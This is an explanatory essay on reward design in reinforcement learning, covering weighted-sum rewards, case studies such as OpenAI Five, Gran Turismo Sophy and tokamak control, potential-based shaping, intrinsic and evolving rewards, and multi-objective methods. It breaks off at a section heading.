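The usual defence of transitivity is that people with circular preferences can lose money indefinitely. Someone who prefers the slow drive to the middle one, the middle one to the fast one, and the fast one to the slow one would pay a little for each exchange and, after three exchanges, have the same drive and less money.

Independence has a similar defence. Suppose an investor values a gamble at its average minus four times its variance, a measure of how widely the results spread. The investor prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0. But a coin toss between 1 and 0 has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, which gives a value of −0.5. The investor would therefore choose a certain 0 over a chance to win 1 with no risk of loss. A defender of the axioms would say that the investor has described the goal incorrectly.

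Psychologists have found many ways that people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that how people pursue a goal is separate from the goal itself. Their theorem assumes that people can express their goals rationally.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that using a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, which may not always be appropriate. One of these axioms, completeness, requires that happiness be comparable with justice, and a walk on the beach with breakfast, but some philosophers deny that such comparisons are possible.

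They also doubt independence because of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a common version, many people refuse to swap a certain million dollars for a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays a million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence requires people to ignore that shared part. Many who understand the puzzle still stand by their answers because they value certainty.

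Nobody in this dispute rejects the theorem, and Abel is a co-author of both papers. *Three Dogmas* recommends that researchers keep using rewards, but that they know what they give up by doing so and consider other ways of describing goals.

Vamplew and colleagues go further and argue that intelligent agents should receive several rewards and keep them separate. They argue partly from biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water and avoiding pain, and the importance of each changes with the situation. Water, for example, is worth more to a thirsty animal. This is weak evidence against using one number, because a single reward function can depend on thirst if the agent observes its thirst.

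Their practical argument is stronger. People's priorities change after training. An agent that has learned about travel time, energy and safety separately can adapt almost at once, while one that has only received their sum has to learn again. The first agent can also explain a bad decision by showing which trade-off it made. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects to the whole reward-based approach, tracing it to behaviourist psychology and to the economists' picture of people as purely self-interested.

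### From existence to design

Even if a taxi company's preferences satisfy all five axioms, so that a suitable reward exists, somebody still has to find it. Vamplew and colleagues note that describing a squirrel as maximising a reward called "survival" doesn't help anyone build one that produces squirrel-like behaviour.

Bowling and colleagues give a procedure for turning preferences into a reward. It ranks every history that consists of one step, or of the same step twice, and for each one finds an equally good gamble between the best and the worst of these histories. It then calculates the rewards and discount factors from those gambles. For example, if waiting one minute is worth −1 and waiting two minutes is worth −1.9, the discount factor for waiting is 0.9.

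The computation is fast, but the procedure needs an enormous number of judgements. If a car observes ten quantities, each at one of ten levels, and can take five actions, there are 50 billion combinations of observation and action. Somebody would have to evaluate about 100 billion short histories in a way that satisfies the axioms.

Given a list of acceptable policies and a complete description of the environment, Abel and colleagues' procedure quickly finds a reward that makes those policies the best or establishes that none exists. But the designer has to know which policies are acceptable, and even a task with only 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion policies that take a fixed action in each state. The designer also has to describe the right environment, because Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward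 that works in both.

*Reward is Enough*, a 2025 set of lecture slides from McGill University, suggests that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better slogan. According to the slides, which cite Abel and colleagues, coming up with the right reward functions is surprisingly easy under certain circumstances. Those circumstances include a finite environment that the designer can describe completely, which rules out settings such as a city street.

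## How do engineers build a reward from many terms by hand?

Nobody can list every acceptable policy for a city street, so engineers usually write the reward by hand. They list the things that matter, turn each into a weighted term, and add the terms. Then they train an agent, watch what it does, change a weight or a term, and train again.

### Tuning the taxi

Take the three taxi drives from the first section. The designer wants the taxi to keep this total low:

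cost = minutes + *w* × hard brakes

The penalty is 20 + 6*w* for the fast drive, 26 + 3*w* for the middle one and 30 for the slow one. Suppose the designer wants the middle drive and starts with *w* = 1.

| *w* | Fast | Middle | Slow | What the taxi learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 29 | 30 | Fast |
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 30 | Slow |
| 1.5 | 29 | 30.5 | 30 | Fast |
| 1.7 | 30.2 | 31.1 | 30 | Slow |

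The first taxi brakes hard six times, so the designer doubles *w*, the weight on hard braking. The next taxi never brakes hard but takes half an hour. Values in between only produce one or the other of these two drives. The switch happens at *w* = 5/3, where the fast and slow drives both have a total penalty of 30 and the middle one still has a penalty of 31.

As the previous section showed, no weight *w* selects the middle drive, because avoiding the first three hard brakes takes more time than avoiding the last three. If the middle drive took 24 minutes, any *w* between 1⅓ and 2 would select it.

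A real designer has no table of drives to consult. After four training runs, the designer knows only that the taxi's behaviour changes abruptly at some weight between 1.5 and 1.7, and could reasonably keep looking for a better weight in that range.

### OpenAI Five: 21 terms for one goal

Dota 2 is a computer game in which two teams of five players each control a character, called a hero, and try to destroy the other team's main building. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, the program that beat the game's world champions in April 2019. Its only goal was to win. But a game lasts about 45 minutes and takes about 20,000 decisions, so the result says little about any one of them. The team therefore gave the program a reward with 21 terms, including these:

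| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero involved |
| Dying | −1 | The hero involved |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero involved |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero involved |

The reward penalises killing an enemy because a kill also brings gold and experience, which have terms of their own, and the deduction stops the same event from counting too much. When terms overlap like this, nobody can tell from a single weight how much an event is worth.

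A barracks also seems to be worth more than winning. The explanation is that every reward except the one for winning or losing shrinks during the game by a factor of

0.6^(minutes played / 10)

After half an hour, the value of a barracks to each hero has fallen to about 1.3, while a win is still worth 5. Heroes grow much stronger and collect more reward as a game goes on, so without this reduction the program would have learned mostly from the late game.

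Two further adjustments deal with the other players. The software subtracts the average reward of the opposing team from each hero's reward, so that one team can gain only at the other's expense. It also shares rewards within a team, according to a setting called team spirit, written τ:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, that hero keeps the whole point when τ is 0, and all five heroes get 0.2 each when τ is 1. A τ of 1 fits the goal, which is for the team to win. Berner and colleagues used lower values early in training because heroes learn basic fighting skills faster when their rewards depend on their own actions.

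The team chose the terms and weights at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes. This worked well enough for OpenAI Five to win 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Unlike a taxi company, the designers could always check their weights, however arbitrary, against the number of games won.

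A smaller experiment used only the reward for winning or losing. The program still learned to beat a hand-written opponent consistently, but it needed far more practice and played the early game worse. So the other 20 terms mostly sped up learning. They are shaping rewards, which guide an agent without defining the goal. The next section explains when such rewards are safe.

### Gran Turismo Sophy: rewarding good manners

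A racing driver has to win and also race fairly. The fairness rules are vague, and human judges called stewards decide each incident in context. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Wurman, Barrett and colleagues describe Gran Turismo Sophy, a Sony agent for a realistic PlayStation racing game. They built its reward from eight kinds of term and tuned the weights by hand for three tracks.

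| Term | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or nothing while off the track |
| Off course | −(time off the track) × speed² |
| Wall | −(time touching a wall) × speed² |
| Tyre slip | A penalty when the tyres slide in a different direction from where they point |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, negative if lost |
| Any collision | −1, whoever caused it |
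| Rear-end collision | −(difference in velocity)² on hitting a car in front |
| Unsporting collision | −1 if the agent was probably at fault |

Several of these terms offset the effects of others. With the progress term alone, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it, because following earned plenty of reward without the risk of a crash. The passing term gave the agent a reason to overtake. It also subtracted points when an opponent gained ground, since otherwise the agent could earn points by repeatedly dropping back and passing the same car.

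Some terms had unexpected effects. On one track, removing the off-course penalty made the average lap 0.6 seconds slower, although one might expect a less careful agent to be faster. The share of laps within the track limits fell from 98% to 90%.

Fairness was the hardest part. The game reports when two cars touch but not who is to blame. Wurman and colleagues tried several formulas for assigning blame, but as the formulas became more accurate, stewards and test drivers found the resulting policies much too aggressive. This may be because an agent loses no reward for causing contact that the formula does not count as its fault. For the final races, they penalised every collision regardless of fault. On the fastest track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, raising this penalty alone made the agent timid, so they added the extra penalty for unsporting collisions there.

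Even then, the team balanced speed and manners by choosing among the thousands of slightly different policies that training had produced, rather than relying on the reward. Software kept the policies on the Pareto front for lap time, collisions and leaving the track, and tested them on particular racing skills. A committee then looked at the scores, charts and videos and picked the policies that seemed the most competitive and best behaved. Finally, test drivers raced against the remaining candidates and reported how it felt. For Sarthe, the team chose two policies, one for the crowded first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one for the rest of the race.

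In July 2021, four Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best players, 86 to 70. They won the October rematch 104 to 52, after changes to the training, the network and some of the rewards. They also received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, while the human team received one. The reward weights produced a range of good candidates, and people made the final trade-off by examining them.

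Later agents for the game still use weighted sums. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) uses a reward with five terms, for progress, leaving the track, hitting walls, large changes in steering and inconsistent steering. The agent drives alone against the clock, so it needs no terms for passing or racing etiquette. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) compares rewards written by a language model with a newer hand-written reward for Sophy. The hand-written reward penalises any contact with another car and has a second, more complex penalty based on an estimate of who was at fault.

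### A plasma controller: targets that multiply

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for research on nuclear fusion. It uses magnetic fields to hold an extremely hot gas, called a plasma, in place. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network in simulation and then used it to control all 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak in Switzerland, 10,000 times a second.

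For each experiment, the designer sets targets such as the plasma's position, electric current and shape. The reward function turns the error on each target into a score between 0 and 1. It then combines the scores with functions such as the geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, rather than simply adding them up. This gives the target with the worst score the most influence, so an excellent current can't make up for a badly misshapen plasma.

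The taxi shows what difference multiplying makes. Suppose its designer scores each drive by

(32 − minutes) × (7 − hard brakes)

The fast drive then scores 12 × 1 = 12, the middle one 6 × 4 = 24 and the slow one 2 × 7 = 14. The middle drive wins, which can't happen with any weighted sum of minutes and brakes. But the limits of 32 and 7 affect the result just as weights do, so the designer has to justify them. With limits of 40 and 10, the scores are 80, 98 and 100, and the slow drive wins.

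Degrave and colleagues also stop a simulated experiment, with a penalty, when the controller breaks an operating limit such as the maximum current in a coil. They use the same method to keep the controller away from conditions that the simulator models badly. Otherwise, they try to specify as little as possible. For example, to hold two plasmas in the machine at once, they reward only steady positions and rising currents and let the controller choose the shapes.

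The controller worked on the real machine without further training. In one test, a reasonable aim was to keep the plasma's current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and its shape within 2 centimetres, and the typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. In one important way, the problem was easier to specify than driving. Physicists could say in advance how accurate each quantity had to be, and the controller could meet all the targets at once, so nobody had to decide how to trade errors in current against errors in shape.

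A follow-up project, *Towards Practical Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2024), aimed to fix the remaining weaknesses, such as limited accuracy and the long training needed for each new task. Changes to the agent's architecture and training procedure made the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurate in simulation.

### Training the task first and the behaviour later

Penalties on movement can keep a robot from learning its task, which is why Freitag and colleagues train the task first and add terms for smoothness and effort later. They sort the terms into two groups and combine them as

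reward = (1 − *w*) × task terms + *w* × behaviour terms

Training starts with *w* at 0. The second stage begins when the task reward has stopped rising and is at least 1.5 times the reward from random actions. The software then raises *w* to its final value over 200,000 steps. It stores the two parts of each reward separately so that it can recalculate the rewards for old experience with the new *w* and keep learning from it.

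The method also helped a mobile robot reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Averaged over three final weights, its success rate rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. The exact timing of the switch mattered little, as long as the first stage was long enough for the agent to learn the task.

But a designer still has to choose the final weight. When *w* was 0.75 on the manipulation tasks, the behaviour terms counted three times as much as the task, and success fell to nearly zero with or without the two stages. At that weight, the agent may earn more by doing nothing than by doing the task, in which case a better order of training can't help.

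### What experts get wrong

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 experts how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92% said by trial and error. They then watched 30 people, mostly graduate students, design one. These participants had research experience or substantial coursework in reinforcement learning.

In the task, an agent moves around a small grid, four squares by four in most sessions, with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and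 thirsty or not.

An easy answer was to give 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step, and all the available algorithms could learn from that reward. Yet 97% of participants added something to it, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of the food and water.

The main cause was a misunderstanding about what the four numbers mean. Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was. One reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than free of hunger, and chose these rewards:

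| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1.0 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |

As a set of ratings, this is fairly sensible. But an agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so it also matters how long it can stay in each situation. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent is lucky enough to reach it without getting thirsty. It eats for about ten steps until it becomes thirsty, then walks back hungry and thirsty. The trip earns roughly

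9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1.0 + 9 × (−1.0) = 3.7

over 28 steps. If the agent stays at the water and keeps drinking, the same 28 steps earn up to 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. Occasional thirst lowers that figure, but staying is still better. The best policy under this reward is therefore to drink forever and never eat. The delivery robot that waits at a customer's door, from an earlier section, fails for the same reason.

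Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. One of them warned aloud against giving a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would stay at the water to collect it. That participant's submitted reward still gave 0.5 points for this state, and it failed when the food and water were far apart.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can suit one learning algorithm or group of settings and work badly with others, a problem they call overfitting. They looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. For 15 of them (68%), a reward they had dropped did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the dropped reward scored about 138,000 over all of training and the final one about 1,000.

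A larger experiment without human participants gave a similar result. It ranked 5,196 reward functions under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and the two rankings had a correlation of just 0.07. So a designer who finds a good reward by trial and error may have found one that works well only with the current settings. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one for the real goal and one to help the algorithm learn, and judging the result by the first.

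The study covers only one small task, and an hour is a short time. Engineers on a real project have more time to notice a problem such as an agent that never eats, but they rarely have a task this simple or a measure of success that everyone accepts.

### A procedure to replace trial and error

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a more systematic method, with three steps that a designer can complete before training. Knox also worked on the study of experts and the review of driving rewards.

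The designer first lists everything the agent should do and asks why each item matters. A taxi should avoid traffic and roadworks because both take time, so the underlying objective is to minimise travel time. It should drive smoothly to spare the passenger discomfort. The designer then finds at least one measurement for each underlying objective, such as trip duration in seconds, cost in dollars, or a passenger's satisfaction rating. If an agent could easily manipulate one measurement, Shi and Knox suggest choosing several, so that the agent can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wants.

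**From measurements to reward terms.** The designer usually ends up with too many measurements, some of which overlap. To choose among them, the designer draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects and gives each measurement a number for how undesirable it is to include in the reward. A measurement counts as covered if it is in the reward or if all its direct causes are covered. The designer then looks for the set with the lowest total that covers everything that matters.

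Suppose a taxi company cares about passenger discomfort and brake wear. Surveying passengers costs 10 and inspecting the brakes costs 8. Hard braking causes both discomfort and wear, sharp turning causes discomfort, and the car can measure each of these causes for 1. Rewarding the car for reducing hard braking and sharp turning therefore covers both concerns at a cost of 2 instead of 18. The cheapest choice is hard to see in a large graph, but Shi and Knox prove that finding it is equivalent to a standard network-flow problem, which computers solve quickly.

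This step depends on a complete graph. If passengers also dislike a hot cabin but the graph has no arrow for that, the reward won't account for it. Replacing effects with their causes also moves the reward away from what people want and towards the means of getting it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes this risk.

The reward is a weighted sum, and the designer finds the weights by asking someone to choose between imaginary trips. Suppose a hard brake is as bad as adding somewhere between 0 and 8 minutes to a trip. The first question might be whether a 20-minute trip with one hard brake is better than a 24-minute trip with none. If the answer is yes, a hard brake is less bad than 4 extra minutes, and the next question changes the 24-minute trip to 22 minutes. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to about half a second.

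With more terms, each answer rules out part of a higher-dimensional space of weights, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms. By contrast, trying five values for each of seven weights took 78,125 training runs in the earlier example. But the answers can't show whether an agent will learn well from the resulting weights, so the problem that Freitag and colleagues studied remains.

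Shi and Knox point out that the answers can never contradict each other, because the method skips any question that earlier answers have settled. This also means that the method can't detect a mistake. If someone answers one question carelessly, the method permanently rules out the correct weight.

It also can't detect that a weighted sum is the wrong formula. A passenger who likes the middle taxi drive best will choose it over the fast one, which under this formula means that *w* is above 2. Every such weight ranks the slow drive above the middle one, so the method skips that comparison. The passenger ends up with the slow drive, and the answers don't reveal the error.

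Shi and Knox report no experiments, so the procedure still needs an empirical test. The hungry and thirsty agent would be a natural first test, because researchers already know how often people fail at that task without help.

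## How can rewards guide learning without changing the goal?

An agent that must make ten correct choices, with four options each time, will succeed by chance about once in a million attempts. With a sparse reward, given only for success, it would learn almost nothing from the failed attempts. Designers therefore add shaping rewards, such as points for getting closer to the target. But the agent receives only the total, so it can't distinguish the shaping rewards from the reward for finishing the task, and it may collect them instead of finishing.

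### A bicycle that went in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward for about half of each circle, while it was getting closer to the goal, and received no penalty for the rest.

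A smaller example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose an agent stands five steps from a target worth 10 points. The designer adds 1 point for each step towards the target and nothing for a step back, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Walking straight to the target earns

(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) + 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9 + 9.6 = 14.5

Stepping forward and back forever earns a point on every second step:

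1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

So the agent does more than three times as well by never arriving. An obvious fix is to deduct 1 point for each step back, which cuts the value of the endless loop to about 0.5.

### Hints that cancel out

In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published an exact version of this repair. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which estimates how promising the situation is. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

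F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this reward never changes which policies are best. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains the result by adding up the extra rewards along a trajectory, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on. After T steps, only two terms remain:

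γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, the first of these shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer makes it zero by giving every final situation a potential of 0. Either way, the hints change the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

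If the potential in the example is minus the distance to the target, it is −5 at the start and 0 at the target. The first step forward earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and stepping back earns 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Hints | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the target | 9.6 | 5 | 14.6 |
| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | 5 | 5 |

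A single loop still gains about 0.1 points, but looping forever adds up to exactly 5 points, the same as the hints on the direct route. Walking to the target scores 9.6 points more than looping, as it would without hints, and the agent now gets useful feedback from its first step.

Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, among hints that depend on a single step, only this form is safe in every environment. Other forms can be safe under additional assumptions. For example, Bahrpeyma describes a method that gives the agent a bonus for exploring and subtracts all of it before the episode ends.

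The Lunar Lander reward from the first section shows why the final potential matters. Its terms for distance, speed, tilt and leg contact are changes in a potential, but the software doesn't set that potential to zero at the end. A craft that comes to rest far from the pad therefore gets a lower return, and the distance hint becomes part of the goal. This is useful here because no other term ties the reward to the pad.

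Many of OpenAI Five's 20 shaping terms don't cancel either. For example, a hero keeps the reward it earns for collecting gold, so the theorem doesn't rule out a policy that earns more reward by collecting gold than by winning.

### What the theorem leaves to the designer

A potential of zero everywhere is safe but gives no help. A bad potential can slow learning, because the theorem covers the ranking of finished policies, not how quickly an agent finds a good one. In a maze, a potential equal to minus the straight-line distance to the target would draw the agent into dead ends close to the target, and the agent would need a lot of experience to learn to avoid them. If training stops too soon, the agent may learn a worse policy than it would have without the potential.

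In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) points out that an ideal potential would be the highest return the agent can expect from each situation. The best action would then always have a value of zero and every worse action a negative value, so the agent would only have to look one step ahead. But a designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task.

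In practice, designers estimate them. In one test problem from the slides, an agent crosses a grid and loses a point with each move, which has an 80% chance of going in the intended direction. The agent therefore needs roughly its distance from the goal divided by 0.8 moves to get there, and the negative of that number is a reasonable potential. In another version, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential then depends on how many flags the agent has collected, which gives it credit for completing part of the task.

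Some simple learning algorithms keep a table of the estimated return from each action in each situation. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that adding potential-based hints to the reward affects learning in the same way as leaving the reward alone and using the potentials as the table's initial estimates. The hints matter less as experience corrects the table.

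Bahrpeyma warns that this equivalence may not hold for neural networks. In theory, adding the same constant to every potential except the one at the end of the task makes no difference, but in experiments with neural networks it affected how well the hints worked. In the walking example, an agent that stands still five steps from the target gets 0.05 points per step. If the designer adds 10 to every potential except the one at the target, the same agent loses 0.05 points per step.

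Potential-based hints also cannot correct a wrong goal. If the taxi's reward penalizes hard braking too little, a good potential only helps the taxi learn the fast, jerky drive sooner.

### When the best reward differs from the task metric

The theorem is useful if an agent will eventually find the best policy. Most agents don't, because their training time, memory and ability to plan are limited. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, therefore judge a reward by how well the agent performs after learning from it. They look for

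r* = the reward *r* in R that maximises E[M(*h*)]

Here R is the set of rewards the designer is willing to consider, and *h* is the complete history of an agent learning from *r*, including its early mistakes. M is the task metric, or fitness, and E is the average over chance and a range of environments. The best reward depends on the learning algorithm, so two different agents can have different best rewards for the same task. If R includes a reward that copies the task metric, the best reward can't do worse than that copy, and it may do better.

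They tested this with the original version of the hungry and thirsty task that Booth and colleagues later used, in which the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. The original grid is six squares by six, divided by walls into four rooms. The task metric counts the steps without hunger over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, so water has no value of its own. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning a number from −1 to 1 to the four possible situations. This one gave the best results:

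| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry only | −0.01 |
| Thirsty only | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |

Many rewards did better than the best one based on hunger alone, and all of those penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. The best penalty was 0.04, the difference between the first two rows of the table. With much larger penalties, agents spent more time free of thirst but ate too little. The person in the previous section whose agent would have kept drinking forever had chosen a penalty of 1.3.

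The simplest reward, a positive number for each step without hunger and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect that their agent explored too little under it. An agent whose estimates start near zero tends to try other actions after one earns a negative reward, but this reward is never negative. On Booth and colleagues' smaller grid, all the available algorithms could learn from a reward like this.

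With unlimited time and a suitable learning algorithm, the simple reward would have been enough, and hints that cancel out might have made learning faster. Other limitations remain however long the agent learns. In a second study, described in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues put a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches it, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked.

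| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 point per worm | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Worms plus a bonus for actions not tried recently | 408.7 |

With a reward for worms alone, the bird gets stuck because it plans as if worms will reappear where it found them before. The best reward adds a bonus for actions the bird hasn't recently taken in the same place, and gives that bonus nearly seven times as much weight as the worm. The bonus is 0 if the bird last took the action there one step ago, 0.5 if it was two steps ago, and close to 1 if it was long ago. This makes the bird search the corridors systematically. A potential-based hint could not have this lasting effect, because it would leave the bird's best plan unchanged, and the bird gets stuck by following that plan.

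Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, show that the advantage depends on what the agent lacks. They let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. The bonus helped at intermediate limits, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, no reward did better than one for worms alone. In the version where the bird can't see the worm, an agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the bird without this memory but with the best reward, so improving the agent would have helped more than improving the reward.

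A reward tuned to compensate for one agent's weaknesses may be wrong for its successor, so a better learning algorithm may require a new reward. The search also needs a task metric that software can calculate for thousands of candidates, so it can't determine how a taxi should weigh minutes against hard brakes.

### Hints that change during training

A hint that helps a beginner may be useless later, so many methods revise their hints as the agent learns. Bahrpeyma reviews twelve families of such methods and asks which preserve the original goal. The review compares existing theory and methods and isn't based on new experiments.

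The cancellation still works if the potential changes at every step, as Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012. The hint for a step is then

γΦ_new(*s′*) − Φ_old(*s*)

where Φ_old is the potential in use when the agent leaves *s*, and Φ_new the one in use when it arrives at *s′*. The next step subtracts the same Φ_new(*s′*), so the terms cancel as before.

Ordinary training software can break this cancellation. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later. If the software updates the potential of the state the agent reached but keeps the old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both restores the cancellation, but the agent then learns from a reward that keeps changing. Bahrpeyma lists as an open problem how fast a hint can change without making learning unstable.

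The guarantee also covers only hints of this form, added to a task reward that stays in place. Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, usually have a different form and can change which policy is best. One recent method uses the agent's own estimates to adjust the bonus whenever the bonus would make a worse action look better. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with rare rewards, this method kept the benefit of curiosity, while earlier corrections did no better than training without a bonus.

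### Rewards that evolve

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) lets the goal itself change. The experiment simulates a population of creatures that eat plants, reproduce and die. They all share one policy, but each inherits its own weights for the reward terms. At the start, a creature receives 0.3 points per unit of food, 1 point per offspring and 0.3 points per coin it picks up. It loses 1 point for dying early, and that penalty never changes. The coins are useless, and collecting them takes time away from eating and reproducing.

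Each creature also inherits an expectation of how much reward it should have earned from each term by a given age. When a mother gives birth, the software compares her actual rewards with these expectations. If she has earned less than expected from coins, her offspring inherits a slightly lower weight for coins and a lower expectation. If she has earned more, both go up. Creatures that waste time on coins have fewer offspring, so over generations most adjustments lower the weight.

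Bailey tested the method by steadily increasing the supply of coins from 10 every ten seconds to either 107 or 150 over 10,000 seconds. A constant supply of 50 coins every ten seconds had always been enough to wipe out a population whose policy and reward were both fixed.

| Condition | Survived, slower increase | Survived, faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy and reward | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
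| Continued learning, fixed reward | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Continued learning, changing reward | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| The same, with bodies also evolving | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Continued learning with a fixed reward only delayed the collapse, because the creatures were still learning to collect coins. In the populations that survived with a changing reward and no bodily evolution, the weight on coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04. When Bailey instead made each coin provide energy and increase the chance of reproduction, the weight rose to its maximum of 1 and all the populations survived.

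The method has limits. When the coins were strongly poisonous, all 12 populations died out after an average of about 5,000 seconds. The weights change only when a creature reproduces, which may be too slow for a sudden danger. Bailey also had to find the starting weights by trial and error, and did only a small number of runs in each condition.

The creatures survived because they gave up something their designer had rewarded, which is a more basic difficulty for anyone who wants an agent to pursue a particular goal. Here that was the right outcome, since Bailey had deliberately chosen a pointless activity, but the same process could remove a reward term for passenger comfort if comfortable taxis were less likely to be copied. To keep that term, a taxi company would have to choose which taxis to copy using a measure of success that already included comfort.

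## What if the objectives are not added together?

The methods in the last two sections all give the agent a single number. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning keep the objectives separate and give the agent a list, or vector, with one entry per objective. A taxi might receive (−1, 0) for a smooth minute and (−1, −1) for a minute with one hard brake. Its return is also a list. Of the three drives in the first section, the fast one has a return of (−20, −6), the middle one (−26, −3) and the slow one (−30, 0).

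If the objectives are not added together, each policy has a list of scores, and two lists can't always be ranked. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. All three drives are on the front, so someone still has to supply a preference, which could be a choice from a menu, a limit, an order of priority or a set of tests.

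### Why a weighted sum misses the middle drive

No weight selects the middle drive, as earlier sections showed. The reason is visible on a graph with hard brakes on the horizontal axis and minutes on the vertical axis, where better drives are lower and further left. For a given weight *w* on hard braking, all the points with the same total cost lie on a straight line. Minimising the cost means sliding that line down and to the left until it touches the last available drive.

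The straight line from the fast drive to the slow one passes through 25 minutes at three hard brakes. The middle drive takes 26 minutes, so it lies just above that line, in a dent in the front. Whatever its slope, a sliding line passes the middle drive before it reaches the last of the other two.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses the term "convex hull" for the set of policies that some weighting can select. Here the convex hull contains only the fast and slow drives, while the Pareto front contains all three.

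### On every trip, or on average?

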